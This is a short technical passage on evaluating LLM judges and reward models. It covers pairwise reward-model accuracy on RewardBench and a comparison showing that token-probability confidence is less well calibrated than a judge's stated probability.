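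Reward models can show the same weakness. The HelpSteer2-Preference team trained models on the comparison data to read both responses and name the better one. The best of these reached 90.0 on RewardBench, below every model in the earlier table. Training them to explain the choice first lowered accuracy to 88.1. The researchers suspect the task is harder because the model has to assess both responses and compare them in one step.

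A directly stated preference probability can be wrong too. On 490 pairs, Landesberg compared two ways of getting a probability from the judge. One used the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B" in the judge's verdict, and the other asked the judge to state the probability that A was better. Where the token probabilities for A averaged about 0.98, A was better 61% of the time. Where the stated probabilities averaged 0.88, A was better 76% of the time. The average error across the probability ranges was 0.27 for the token probabilities and 0.12 for the stated ones. A developer who wants to check the strict win probability or the half-credit rule against direct comparisons should therefore count repeated choices, preferably by people, instead of trusting a judge's confidence in a single verdict.
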